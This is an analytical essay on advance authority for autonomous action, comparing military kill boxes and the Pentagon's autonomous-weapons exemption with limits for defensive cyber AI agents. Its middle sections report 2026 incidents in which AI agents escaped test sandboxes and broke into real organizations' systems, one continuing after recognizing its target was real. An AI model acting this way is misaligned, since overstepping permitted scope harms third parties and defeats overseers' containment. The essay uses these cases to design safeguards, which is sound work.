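Suppose an enemy armored column is using a road 20 km ahead of an American division. The commander of the land forces, whose operation the air force is supporting, consults the commanders above, below and alongside, then opens a purple box from 06:00 to 09:00. The box covers a grid square 10 nautical miles on a side. Aircraft must stay above 15,000 feet, and shells must stay below 13,000 feet.

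That altitude limit restricts how the guns can fire. Ignoring air resistance, a shell fired at angle θ to a range R peaks at a height of R × tan θ / 4. A 20 km shot at 30 degrees peaks at about 9,500 feet, which is within the limit. At 45 degrees it peaks at about 16,400 feet, among the aircraft, so the gunners would need separate coordination.

Without the box, an air strike this close to the division would need the ground commander's approval in near real time, according to *JP 3-09*, the US manual on joint fire support. With it, a pilot who finds a tank at 06:40 may attack without calling the commander or having a controller direct the strike. The artillery may also fire, whereas in a blue box it would have to coordinate first.

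Staff must publish the box's type, hours and other details so that aircraft and ground troops with no part in the attack stay out. Fillman and DeFore (2022) report in *Kill Box Update 2022* that the working group revising the manual wanted every box to appear on the airspace control order, the official list of airspace rules, or in an update to it. In the opening phase of past large wars, staff sometimes updated that order every two hours. A moving target may be gone before the next update, so the manual provides other options for urgent cases.

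The box closes at 09:00, or earlier if the division advances faster than planned. Missing the closing message is more dangerous than missing the opening one, because the crew may bomb friendly troops rather than just ask for an approval it doesn't need. *JP 3-09* has staff confirm with every liaison team that a change has gone out. Crews also have to allow for a weapon's time in flight, so a bomb that falls for 30 seconds must leave the aircraft by 08:59:30 if the box closes at 09:00. The military restricts distribution of its current kill box manual, so outsiders cannot check the detailed closing procedure.

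### What a kill box leaves undecided

*JP 3-09* says that opening a box is "not authorization to fire indiscriminately into the area". The rules of engagement and the law of war still apply. If the pilot sees six trucks on the road at 06:40, the open box means that attacking them should not endanger friendly forces or disrupt another unit's plans, but it does not establish whether the trucks carry soldiers or refugees.

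The box can also increase the chance that a mistake about the trucks kills people. It removes a call that was meant to coordinate forces, but the officer who answered might have known that a village was evacuating along that road. A commander who opens a box therefore needs to pass on such knowledge beforehand.

A no-fire area, for example around a hospital, limits advance authority by place. It bans fire into the area and fire elsewhere whose effects would reach it. The headquarters that set up the area can still approve individual missions, and a unit attacked from inside it can use the minimum force needed to protect itself.

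### The same limits for an agent

An AI agent's owner can use similar limits. For an agent that defends a hospital's office network at night, they might look like this:

| Limit | Kill box | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Place | One grid square, with altitude limits | 600 listed office laptops, and no medical equipment |
| Action | Attacks on lawful surface targets | Cutting a laptop off from the network, but not deleting files or changing passwords |
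| Hours | 06:00 to 09:00 | 20:00 to 06:00, when no analyst is on duty |
| Rate | Set by other orders | Five laptops an hour |
| Total damage | Set by other orders | 20 laptops disconnected at once |

Without the total limit, an agent that had misread the situation could disconnect 50 laptops in a ten-hour night at five an hour. The total limit would stop it after four hours, and the hourly limit gives someone time to notice the mistake before then. Like the pilot over the trucks, the agent must still work out whether each laptop is compromised, because being on the list makes a laptop eligible for disconnection but isn't evidence that it is compromised.

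The owner can also set different limits for different equipment. *JP 3-52* lets commanders accept a higher risk of hitting their own drones than their own crewed aircraft. Similarly, a hospital could allow more mistakes with spare laptops than with laptops used on the wards.

A change in the agent's surroundings can make old limits meaningless. Nguyen (2026), in *Who May Command?*, an essay on authority over AI, argues that any change to an agent's tools, data access, objective, environment or degree of autonomy should require new authorization. Requiring it for every small change would produce so many requests that people would approve them without reading them. The rule makes most sense for changes that affect what the agent can reach or damage, such as a move from a test network to a live one.

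### The boundary failures of July 2026

Soon after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic reported that its own agents had got into outside organizations' systems during hacking tests. Like OpenAI, Anthropic had turned off some safeguards for the tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes agents that had to find a hidden piece of information in a fictional network. According to their instructions, they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside testing company had left the connection open. The instructions also set no limits on where to look. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six, about one in 23,500, in which agents got into real systems belonging to three organizations.

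In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. The agents attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another run, an agent that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one. A list of permitted systems would have ruled out that scan. But a list that used only company names could still have led the agents in the first four runs to the wrong company, so owners should identify systems by something harder to confuse, such as an equipment number or a cryptographic certificate.

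Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied mainly on the configuration of the test environment. It now asks its testing partners to check that the environment is sealed before every evaluation, to state the permitted targets and actions, and to run a monitor that ends any test that goes outside them. It also asks them to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". An agent that believes the second sentence may mistake a real system for a simulated one. Similarly, a pilot who is told that a kill box contains no friendly troops may mistake any who have wandered in for the enemy, whereas an order not to attack friendly troops would still protect them.

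OpenAI's test environment had a barrier with one permitted opening, through which agents could install software packages. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents got out through a flaw in the service that ran this opening. So the barrier failed even though nobody had left a connection open by mistake.

OpenAI also missed chances to react. In its later technical report, OpenAI describes a monitoring alert on June 27 that led staff to the test, but the staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of the package service. Staff then took it offline. Testing resumed on July 7. The next day, agents got through the same service again through a different flaw, and between July 11 and 13 they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19.

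A limit on the number of actions might have helped. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events from the break-in, spread over a weekend. That is roughly 350 an hour, so a limit of 60 outside actions an hour would have been reached in about ten minutes. The limit would have to be enforced somewhere the agents could not alter, so not in the package service they had already taken over.

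An agent can't be confined to a sealed network when its task needs the internet. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked real people and organizations in tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic says the testers had deliberately given its model internet access. In that case, the limits had to come from rules about what the model could do online and from someone enforcing them.

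Armies have also had boundaries that their software did not implement. Fillman and DeFore found that after the 2005 manual redefined kill boxes, its writers assumed that command software would adopt the new definition, but the software that produced the airspace control order never did. The 2014 and 2018 editions gave crews instructions they could not carry out on their systems, and the doctrine writers did not discover this until 2020. The doctrine writers then tested a workable format on the actual systems. A company should also test its agent's limits on the actual systems.

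Whether an attack stops can also depend on the agent itself. In Anthropic's incidents, the oldest of the three models kept attacking after recognizing that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. It helps if an agent stops by itself, but its owner should set the limits on the assumption that it won't.

### When the target leaves the zone

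A truck three kilometers from the edge of the kill box, driving toward the edge at 60 km/h, will be outside in three minutes. A pilot whose bomb takes 30 seconds to fall must release it before the truck is within 500 meters of the edge. After that, the pilot needs approval from whoever controls the next area, because the permission applies only inside the kill box.

A larger box would give the pilot more time but would put more friendly troops and civilians at risk. In certain situations, US doctrine lets a commander fire across a boundary at a positively identified enemy without coordination, preferably with weapons whose effects someone can observe.

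For the hospital's agent, the equivalent is an intruder who moves from an office laptop into a supplier's network. The agent can close the hospital's side of the connection, save the evidence and alert both organizations. It should not follow the intruder, even though stopping the attack there might protect other hospitals. The military exception depends on positive identification, and Anthropic's agents repeatedly misjudged whose systems they were in. The supplier, which bears the risk, could extend the zone by agreeing beforehand to let the agent act on named machines.

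### When the effect spreads beyond the zone

An attack inside a box can do harm outside it. For example, smoke from a shell can drift over a neighboring unit, and *JP 3-09* normally requires coordination with that unit first. Advance authority therefore needs to limit where a weapon's effects can go as well as where it lands.

One of Anthropic's incidents shows how large the difference can be for software. An agent published a malicious package on a public software registry, expecting only its fictional target to install it. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company the agent had not known existed, and the agent used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. A limit of five actions an hour would not have prevented this, because publishing the package was a single action.

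Some defensive actions spread in the same way. Disconnecting one laptop affects one employee, but disconnecting the server that checks passwords could lock out 400. The agent's total limit should count all 400, so someone has to record which systems depend on which. When nobody knows how far an action will spread, as with publishing software or changing a setting that every machine copies, the owner should require a person's approval.

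## The local-defense exemption in US autonomous weapons policy

Directive 3000.09 is the U.S. Department of Defense's standing policy on weapons that can choose their own targets. It normally requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before development and again before use. The local-defense exemption removes that requirement for certain supervised weapons that protect bases and crewed ships, vehicles or aircraft from very fast or very large attacks.

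The current public version of the policy dates from January 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), it does not ban autonomous weapons, contrary to some news reports.

### Which weapons count as autonomous

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets with no further action by an operator. The Phalanx gun in automatic mode meets this definition even though it only applies preset rules, so the term covers fixed automatic systems as well as anything an AI agent might run. A weapon that a person watches and can stop is still autonomous, and the directive calls it "operator-supervised".

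A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. It needs no senior review unless the military also intends to use it in an autonomous mode. Whether a weapon needs review can therefore depend more on its intended use than on its hardware. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones, which could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision on each target.

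The phrase "specific target group" is also loose. An operator may select a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not tanks in general. Just Security describes a drone swarm sent to attack such a formation that arrives 20 minutes later to find the tanks have scattered. The directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt for them one by one.

### Two approvals

The first review comes before formal development, which for most weapons starts once engineers have finished a preliminary design. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. They must verify that the design lets people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its commander intends, and that its targeting method accounts for the risk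 to everything else nearby.

The second review comes before fielding, and the under secretary for acquisition takes the place of the under secretary for research. The officials accepted plans in the first review, but now they need evidence of realistic tests, trained operators, a completed legal review, and engineers' ability to quickly reprogram a weapon that does not behave as intended.

The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper that describes "appropriate" as "a flexible term", and explains that human judgment does not require manual control of each shot. A captain who loads an Aegis doctrine statement hours before an attack could therefore meet the standard of appropriate human judgment.

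In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of each waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, so the public cannot tell how strict the process is.

### The conditions of the exemption

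The local-defense exemption is in paragraph 1.2.d(2), and a weapon must meet every condition there to qualify. The directive does not define "local", "time-critical" or "saturation", so the table gives their ordinary meanings.

| Condition | Meaning | A weapon that would fail it |
|---|---|---|
| Operator-supervised | A person can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage | A drone that hunts for targets after its radio link shuts down |
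| Materiel targets | Equipment, not people | A sentry gun that fires at intruders on foot |
| Local defense | Protection of a particular place or platform | Missiles that search for enemy launchers 200 km away |
| Time-critical or saturation attack | Too little time, or too many incoming weapons, for ordinary procedures | A gun that fires at a slow, solitary balloon |
| Installation with personnel, or platform with people on board | Lives at risk on the defended side | A gun that guards an unstaffed fuel store |

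The first and fourth conditions are in tension because supervision is weakest in a saturation attack. When too many drones arrive at once, an operator who must approve each shot lets some through. If a supervisor falls behind instead, the weapon fires at targets nobody has checked. When every target is a drone, a mistake wastes one interceptor. Near a busy airport, a mistake could destroy an airliner, and it would be hard to argue that the supervisor could intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage" occurred.

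The speed of an attack is a good reason to let a weapon fire without waiting for human approval, but not to skip a review that takes place months or years earlier. The best justification for the exemption is probably that the military has operated guns such as the Phalanx for decades, so three senior officials would learn little by reviewing another one. That argument does not extend to a defensive weapon that works in a new way.

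### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the directive, from November 2012, already exempted local defense, which covered static defense of manned installations and onboard defense of manned platforms. It allowed any target "with the exception of selecting humans as targets". The 2023 version replaced that phrase with "materiel targets" and extended the exemption to networked defense, so the weapon no longer has to be at the place it protects.

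The department also added an exemption for operator-supervised weapons that defend "operationally deployed" uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It keeps the conditions on supervision and materiel targets but drops the words "local defense" and "time-critical or saturation attacks". If, near a hostile coast, a single crewed boat slowly approaches an uncrewed patrol boat that has an automatic gun, the gun's designers can still rely on the exemption, although no American lives are at risk and an operator probably has time to decide. This exemption has the weakest justification of those for armed defense. An uncrewed boat needs some protection, but an operator can fire remotely to provide it, and remote approval is impractical only when the attack is fast or the link is jammed. A jammed link would also cut off the supervision that the exemption requires.

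Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, called it "not a major policy change" (Breaking Defense, 2023). That fairly describes the directive as a whole, but the exemptions became broader.

### Rules that still apply to exempt weapons

An exempt weapon does not need the two senior reviews, but the rest of the directive still applies. Its designers must still allow for appropriate human judgment, and its military service must train its operators, have lawyers review it and test it against enemies who adapt. The display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the weapon performs, a distinction that confused crews in 2003.

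The weapon must also finish its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander intends. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. Suppose a commander authorizes a gun to fire at drones within 5 km of a base for 30 minutes. If a drone retreats to 6 km, the gun must stop firing at it or get an operator's input. If no operator responds, the gun must not continue.

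The directive allows some risk. Its glossary defines minimizing failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and says that a weapon that never fires would not meet this standard.

The exemption mostly removes independent scrutiny. It also removes the duty to verify that a weapon's targeting logic accounts for "risks to non-targets", which appears only in the senior review. That check covers the error that killed the Tornado's crew, when Patriot's criteria for a missile were broad enough to include a friendly jet. Patriot seems to fit the local-defense exemption because it defends bases and troops against missiles.

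The directive does not name who decides that a weapon is exempt from review, so the service that wants the weapon may make that decision itself. Officials must document the decision before development and again before fielding. A working group of specialists from across the department advises on whether a weapon needs review, but only on request.

### When a weapon changes

A weapon that has passed senior review needs a new review, at both stages, if it changes so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets may change, or the enemy countermeasures it is likely to face. For example, if officials approved an autonomous torpedo for the open ocean, the Navy could not move it to coastal waters full of fishing boats without a new review.

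When an exempt weapon that never had a senior review is modified, the directive requires one only if the new version's intended use falls outside the exemptions. The Army could therefore replace an exempt defensive system's fixed rules with an AI agent without a senior review, provided the system still did the same job under supervision. Testers would have to check that the change had not weakened critical safety features, but no senior official would have to decide whether the change was wise. A better rule would require senior review whenever an exempt weapon's method of choosing targets changes substantially.

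### Three hard cases

*An AI agent runs a base's networked defense.* Three launchers stand up to 20 km from the base, and the agent chooses which one fires at each incoming missile. The 2023 wording allows for the distance, but the agent cannot serve as the supervisor because the glossary defines an operator as a person. If a person supervises and the agent can attack only incoming weapons, the system appears to be exempt. The system would not be exempt if the agent could also order a strike on the site that launched the missiles.

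It is also unclear whether the agent is part of the weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that officials still think of an autonomous weapon as the drone or munition, and that the definition should extend to software that selects targets and commands weapons. If officials treat the agent as separate software, the directive doesn't apply to it, whereas an agent treated as part of the defense can use the exemption. It avoids senior review either way, but the directive's rules on testing, human judgment and stopping apply only if it is part of the defense. The proposed definition is worth adopting because it would bring the agent under those rules, and it would work better with the stricter rule on modifications.

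*The target is an aircraft with a pilot.* "Materiel" ordinarily covers military equipment, including aircraft, and the directive makes no exception for equipment with people inside. The condition is most naturally read as requiring the weapon to aim at equipment, even if people may die. The same reading would cover a truck speeding toward a base's gate. At 60 km/h, a truck 300 meters away arrives in 18 seconds, so the threat is time-critical, but the driver may be a lost civilian. The rules of engagement and the law of war still apply in both cases. Army practice is also stricter than the exemption, since a Patriot crew normally needs an outside order to fire at an aircraft.

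*A forward battery counts as defensive.* Suppose the Army puts a battery with a range of 100 km at an outpost with 40 soldiers, 30 km from a hostile border, so that it can reach 70 km into the other country. The exemption doesn't limit a weapon's range or an installation's location, but it covers only the interception of attempted attacks. It would cover firing at a jet diving toward the outpost but not at one patrolling its own country's airspace. Software that judges by speed and heading may confuse the two. The commander could reduce the risk by allowing automatic fire only within, say, 20 km.

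Combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region or function, must ensure that nobody uses an exempt weapon in a way the exemptions don't cover without specific approval. That duty is the main safeguard in the third case, because the battery may have been purely defensive when the Army bought it.

### No counterpart for cyber agents

Directive 3000.09 does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities". A military agent that breaks into an attacker's servers therefore needs no review under it, however independently the agent acts. Other orders and laws, some of them secret, restrict such operations. There is no public cyber equivalent of the local-defense exemption. An equivalent would have to define what is local on a network and who counts as a supervisor. The directive also doesn't bind private companies, so a hospital or bank that wants to give an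 agent standing authority has to write its own rules.

### The order to revise the directive

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, President Trump ordered an updated directive within 90 days, by September 3, and a review of it every year after that. No revised version appeared to be public by early December, so the January 2023 text remains the latest available. The Pentagon may have finished a revision without releasing it. By law, it must tell the congressional defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain the reasons.

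The memorandum indicates the direction of the revision. It calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of unnecessary barriers, but also for systems that are reliable and controllable and that respect the chain of command. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". The local-defense exemption is stricter because it requires that a supervisor be able to step in before unacceptable damage occurs. If the revision replaced the exemption's standard with the memorandum's, a weapon could qualify even if its operator could act only after a mistaken shot.

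### The defense bill in Congress

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version of the fiscal year 2027 defense bill on June 10. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the bill would require that people be able to supervise autonomous weapons, stop them and take manual control. The weapons would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The bill would write the existing review process into law and forbid the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

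The bill would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. This may be its most useful provision for defensive weapons, because people outside the service that operates an exempt system might otherwise never learn of a near miss. But the bill relies heavily on the Pentagon's independent testing office, whose budget the administration has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

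Liang links the Senate's interest to unease about the administration's AI policies, including the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The House committee's version requires the Pentagon to update the directive with many of the same issues in mind, but lets it decide more of the details.

None of these provisions appeared to have become law by early December. The full House passed its bill 216 to 212 on July 22, according to Lee's *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). A week earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked the Senate's version over the war with Iran. The House also arranged to attach a disputed voting bill to its version before sending it to the Senate.

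### A command for autonomous warfare

On September 30, Defense Secretary Hegseth announced plans for Autonomous Warfare Command, a headquarters under a four-star officer that would bring together the military's scattered drone programs. Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets the schedule. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and wants the command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027.

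A new combatant command needs authorization from Congress. Liang reports that the Senate bill would require a command for robotic and autonomous systems, though the Senate Armed Services Committee describes its bill as permitting one. If Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary," according to the memo.

Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", which could include buying weapons. The command might then buy a defensive drone system, conclude that the system is exempt from senior review, and be responsible for keeping its use within the exemption. Its approved mission is to build unmanned forces rapidly, so it would have a strong incentive to read the exemption broadly. An office outside the command should confirm each exemption before the command fields the system. The existing working group could do this if its advice became mandatory.

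## Standing authority in cyber defense

A hospital or bank that writes its own rules for a defensive agent already has some experience with standing authority, because its security software takes many actions without human approval. The mail filter quarantines suspicious messages, and the firewall drops connections from addresses on a blocklist. The organization still has to decide which stronger responses the agent may take without approval.

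### A ladder of responses

Responses differ mainly in reach (how many people and systems they affect) and reversibility (how quickly and completely someone can undo them). The last column of the table gives common practice, which varies between organizations.

| Response | Who feels a mistake | How to undo it | Usual practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking traffic | People who need that address or website | Delete the rule, in seconds | Automatic |
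| Isolating a machine | Its user, or everyone who relies on it if it is a server | Reconnect it, in minutes | Often automatic for laptops, seldom for servers |
| Disabling an account | Its owner, and any program that logs in with it | Re-enable it, then repair interrupted jobs | Sometimes automatic for ordinary staff, approval for administrators |
| Patching a live system | Every user of the system | Return to the old version, if that still works | Automatic for laptops, approval for servers |
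| Shutting down a service | All its users, and other services that depend on it | Restart it, often over hours | Approval by a manager |
| Acting on someone else's computer | Strangers, perhaps abroad | Often impossible for the defender | Governments only, with legal authority |

The order is approximate. Blocking an address that belongs to a large cloud provider can cut staff off from hundreds of unrelated websites. Disabling a stolen account can stop the overnight backup if the backup logs in with the same account. Patching is normally good practice, but a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of computers in July 2024.

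*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) lists five tests that the NCSC offered in September 2026 for judging the risk of automating a defensive action: reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Suppose a hospital wants its software to block any device with 1,000 failed logins in a minute. On the visitors' wireless network, a wrong block annoys one visitor. On the network that links ambulances to the emergency department, faulty software in an ambulance might keep retrying an old password, and the block would stop the crew from sending a patient's heart trace ahead. In both cases the block reaches one device and anyone can lift it in seconds, but the ambulance network is so critical that a person should decide.

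An AI agent's actions can be hard to predict. If told to "contain the intrusion," it could do anything from blocking an address to taking the patient records offline. Its owner should therefore authorize particular responses on particular systems.

### What Feaver and Geers concluded

Feaver and Geers found that computer networks share three features of nuclear war that had pushed leaders toward pre-delegation: speed, surprise and specialization. Malicious code can do its damage before a commander has collected any evidence, so they thought even an officer with advance permission might be too slow and some responses would have to be automatic. Surprise is routine, since antivirus companies were already gathering more than 100,000 new samples of malicious code a day. Few political leaders understand hacking well enough to direct a response during an attack, but writing instructions beforehand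 gives them time to work out what outcome they want.

Feaver and Geers infer that cyber permissions may need looser conditions than the nuclear ones, because nobody can list every attack in advance. But looser conditions leave more to the judgment of whoever holds the permission, which was Bundy's worry about the nuclear instructions.

Pre-delegation is harder to justify against cyber attacks than against ballistic missiles. A missile can be traced to its source, but most cyber investigations end at a hijacked computer that the hacker has abandoned. Cyber attacks also do less harm, so leaders have less reason to accept the risks of advance permission.

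Feaver and Geers expect any standing authority to be mainly defensive, because defenders of their own network don't need to know who is attacking in order to stop the attack. In 2008 malicious code got into US Central Command's networks through a flash drive in a laptop in the Middle East. Investigators suspected a foreign intelligence agency but never established which one. The Pentagon banned flash drives worldwide anyway, which closed that route regardless of who had used it. System administrators already have the authority to protect their own machines in this way, so Feaver and Geers doubt that administrators need a new grant of authority.

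### The test of 2025 and 2026

Attacks run largely by AI have since tested this reasoning. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about 30 organizations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. A few of the intrusions succeeded. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen many more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security testers built to let AI agents carry out a break-in. One of these, Artex, was reportedly used in an October attack on the European Commission.

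The argument from speed is now stronger because, according to the NCSC, a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can be found in minutes.

The argument from surprise is currently weaker. The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses that the frameworks exploit, and the frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect. A defender can write a fairly narrow condition, such as "isolate any laptop that tries to log in to 20 other machines within a minute", and expect it to catch a good share of these attacks. This may not last. The NCSC warns that future frameworks may be stealthier, and KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, a test with no deliberately planted flaw.

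Attribution has become harder. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, so recognizing the tool doesn't identify the attacker. Over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security tests. A victim who struck back at once might have hit an AI company's test equipment, or a third party's computer that the attack had passed through, over an attack that no person had ordered. Anthropic needed about ten days to map the 2025 campaign, even though it could read the attackers' accounts, which a victim cannot do.

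The case for confining advance permission to the defender's own network is therefore stronger than it was in 2017, but that cannot be the only limit. Feaver and Geers thought automated responses should be easy to authorize as long as they are defensive. Shutting down a hospital's patient records system is defensive in their sense, yet it could do more harm than the intruder. Their conclusion fits the milder responses on the ladder, but the drastic ones need a further limit based on reversibility.

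### Why defenders cannot use AI as attackers do

Dave Chismon, who wrote the NCSC's September post, starts from Halvar Flake's maxim that defenders' problems are political. An attacker's AI gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because the exploit works or the malware "calls home", but a defender's AI often does not. Attackers also lose little when an attempt fails, while defenders act on live systems that other people are using. A patch can take down the VPN that staff use to work remotely, and a new firewall rule can break part of the business. Chismon thinks some board members would see little difference between an attacker who takes down the company's systems and a defender who does so by mistake, and concludes that a person has to weigh each action and answer for it.

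The missing signal is the weaker half of this argument, because defenders can often create one, for example by repeating an attack after a fix to see whether it still works. Confirming that the fix has not broken a monthly payroll job is much harder. The harm from mistakes is the more lasting problem, but a bad server patch does much more harm than one wrongly blocked address, so this problem does not justify requiring a person's approval for every action.

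Chismon suggests starting with low-risk uses, such as having AI summarize threat reports for human analysts. Heaton (2026), in *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers*, describes the NCSC's starting point as tasks in which the tool only advises, covers a limited set of systems, and leaves mistakes easy to undo. That is stricter than current practice for fixed automatic systems, which already isolate laptops on their own. The extra caution is reasonable because agents are less predictable, though an agent that can only isolate one of 600 listed laptops is not much less predictable than a fixed rule.

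Heaton, who advises small businesses, also points out that an AI product cannot get a change request approved, whereas a director can free up time for patching in an afternoon. Freeing up that time would help many organizations more than a faster agent would. Chismon warns them not to wait for AI defenses, which the NCSC does not yet consider reliable.

### What the six agencies would let an agent do

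The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the six agencies' joint guidance, recommends that owners classify an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. A person should approve any action where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a system reset or the deletion of critical records. Any request to delete logs should wait for a person's review, which would have stopped the patching agent that wiped the firewall logs.

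The agencies recommend that software check an agent's permission at each action, because an intruder can exploit an approval that dates from when the agent started up. They also say an agent should not be able to change its own privileges, and any authority it passes on should have an expiry time and a record of who granted what. They advise owners to give an agent little autonomy at first and add more as they learn how it behaves.

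Two of the agencies' recommendations need adjusting for defensive agents. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a person also approve when the stakes are high. Because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, the approving agent should run on a different model and look at different data. The agencies also want an agent to stop and call a person whenever it is uncertain. Stopping does little harm when the agent handles purchasing, but an intruder can create uncertainty to stop an agent that guards a network. That agent should therefore keep the ability to take a few mild actions when it is uncertain, as it should when it loses its connection.

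### Cyber Shield

The NCSC hopes to automate more than this eventually. It is developing Cyber Shield with the UK's science and technology department, and first mentioned the plan in April 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber field doubts promise of Cyber Shield*. "Red" agents would attack a network to find its weaknesses and "blue" agents would defend it, as human red and blue teams do in exercises. This could supply some of the signal Chismon finds missing, because a red agent can test a blue agent's fix by attacking again.

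The NCSC lists six functions for the planned Cyber Shield. One is scanning British networks for exposed weaknesses, which already happens in some form. Fully autonomous repair does not exist yet, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*, and the NCSC has set no timeline. Agents in different organizations would also share what they learn. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Touts National Scale, AI-Powered “Cyber Shield” for Defense* reports that the plan includes automatically blocking known malicious domains and networks nationwide.

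Blocking a domain is the mildest response on the ladder when one company does it, but a national block affects the whole country. If the system blocked 5,000 domains a day and made one mistake in 10,000, it would cut the country off from a legitimate website every two days on average. If organizations share alerts, one agent's false alarm could also trigger the same response in many of them. A national block should therefore have its own approval rule, even if each organization may automatically block domains for itself.

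The division of authority is also unsettled. The NCSC wants the agents to work under the control of the organizations that own the networks, but within limits set by owners, government bodies or regulators, who may disagree. During an attack, a regulator might want a water company's agent to disconnect the controls of a treatment plant that the company wants to keep running. Someone has to decide beforehand whose limits take priority.

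Security companies welcomed the plan but doubted its speed. Michael Adjej of Illumio told Computer Weekly that old equipment and slow patching will keep defense from running at true machine speed. Michael Jepson of CybaVerse said attackers mostly get in through weak passwords and poor configuration, which an agent might not flag. In November, the NCSC said established good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen, which supports Jepson's point.

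### Acting on someone else's computer

The top of the ladder is different because a hospital cannot give its agent a right that the hospital itself lacks. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, makes it a crime to break into a computer without authorization and has no exception for a victim pursuing an attacker. Bills to create one, introduced in 2017 and 2019, did not pass.

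US law enforcement normally needs a court's permission. In 2011 the government took down Coreflood, a botnet (a group of hijacked computers under one operator's control). According to Feaver and Geers, the Justice Department had to notify users, and the FBI needed their authorization before anyone removed the malware from their computers. Since 2016 a single judge has been able to issue a warrant for remote searches of hijacked computers in many parts of the country. This is quicker but still far too slow for an attack that takes minutes.

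Military operations abroad need authority from the president or the defense secretary. A 2012 directive by President Obama required the president's specific approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with a memorandum known as NSPM-13, which reportedly lets the president delegate defined operations to the defense secretary. The defense act for fiscal year 2019 also allows the president and the defense secretary to authorize US Cyber Command to act in foreign networks if Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing" campaign of cyber attacks against the United States. The memorandum and any later changes to it are secret, so outsiders cannot tell how far down the chain of command the authority now extends.

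Feaver and Geers had expected something like this. They thought cyber pre-delegation was even more likely than the nuclear kind to extend beyond defense, because the weapons are less destructive. They would first ask the other country's police and network administrators for help. If that failed or there was no time, Cyber Command might end only the malicious process on the attacking computer, and shut down the whole machine only if it had to. They also suggested forbidding disruption of the adversary's computers unless nothing else could stop a grievous attack.

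These conditions are hard for an agent to meet. The attacking computer may belong to a foreign hospital whose staff don't know a hacker is using it, and Anthropic's agents repeatedly failed to recognize whose systems they were in. Discarding the hostile traffic usually gives a person enough time to decide on any further action. An AI agent should therefore have no standing authority to act on other people's computers unless the owners have agreed to it.

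### Ransomware in a hospital at night

Ransomware encrypts an organization's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. In a hypothetical case, a hospital's security agent detects it on a finance office laptop at 3:10 a.m. An administrator's account has also begun logging in to a new machine every 20 seconds. The analyst on call needs ten minutes to connect and assess the situation, by which time the intruder could reach 30 machines.

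Some steps are easy to authorize in advance. The agent can isolate the finance laptop, since its user is asleep, and block the address that the malware contacts. Disabling the administrator's account would slow the attack most, but the pharmacy system may use the same account to send drug orders to the wards. If staff have listed such dependencies, the agent can disable accounts that no clinical system uses and page the analyst about the others. The agent should have no access to infusion pumps or bedside monitors.

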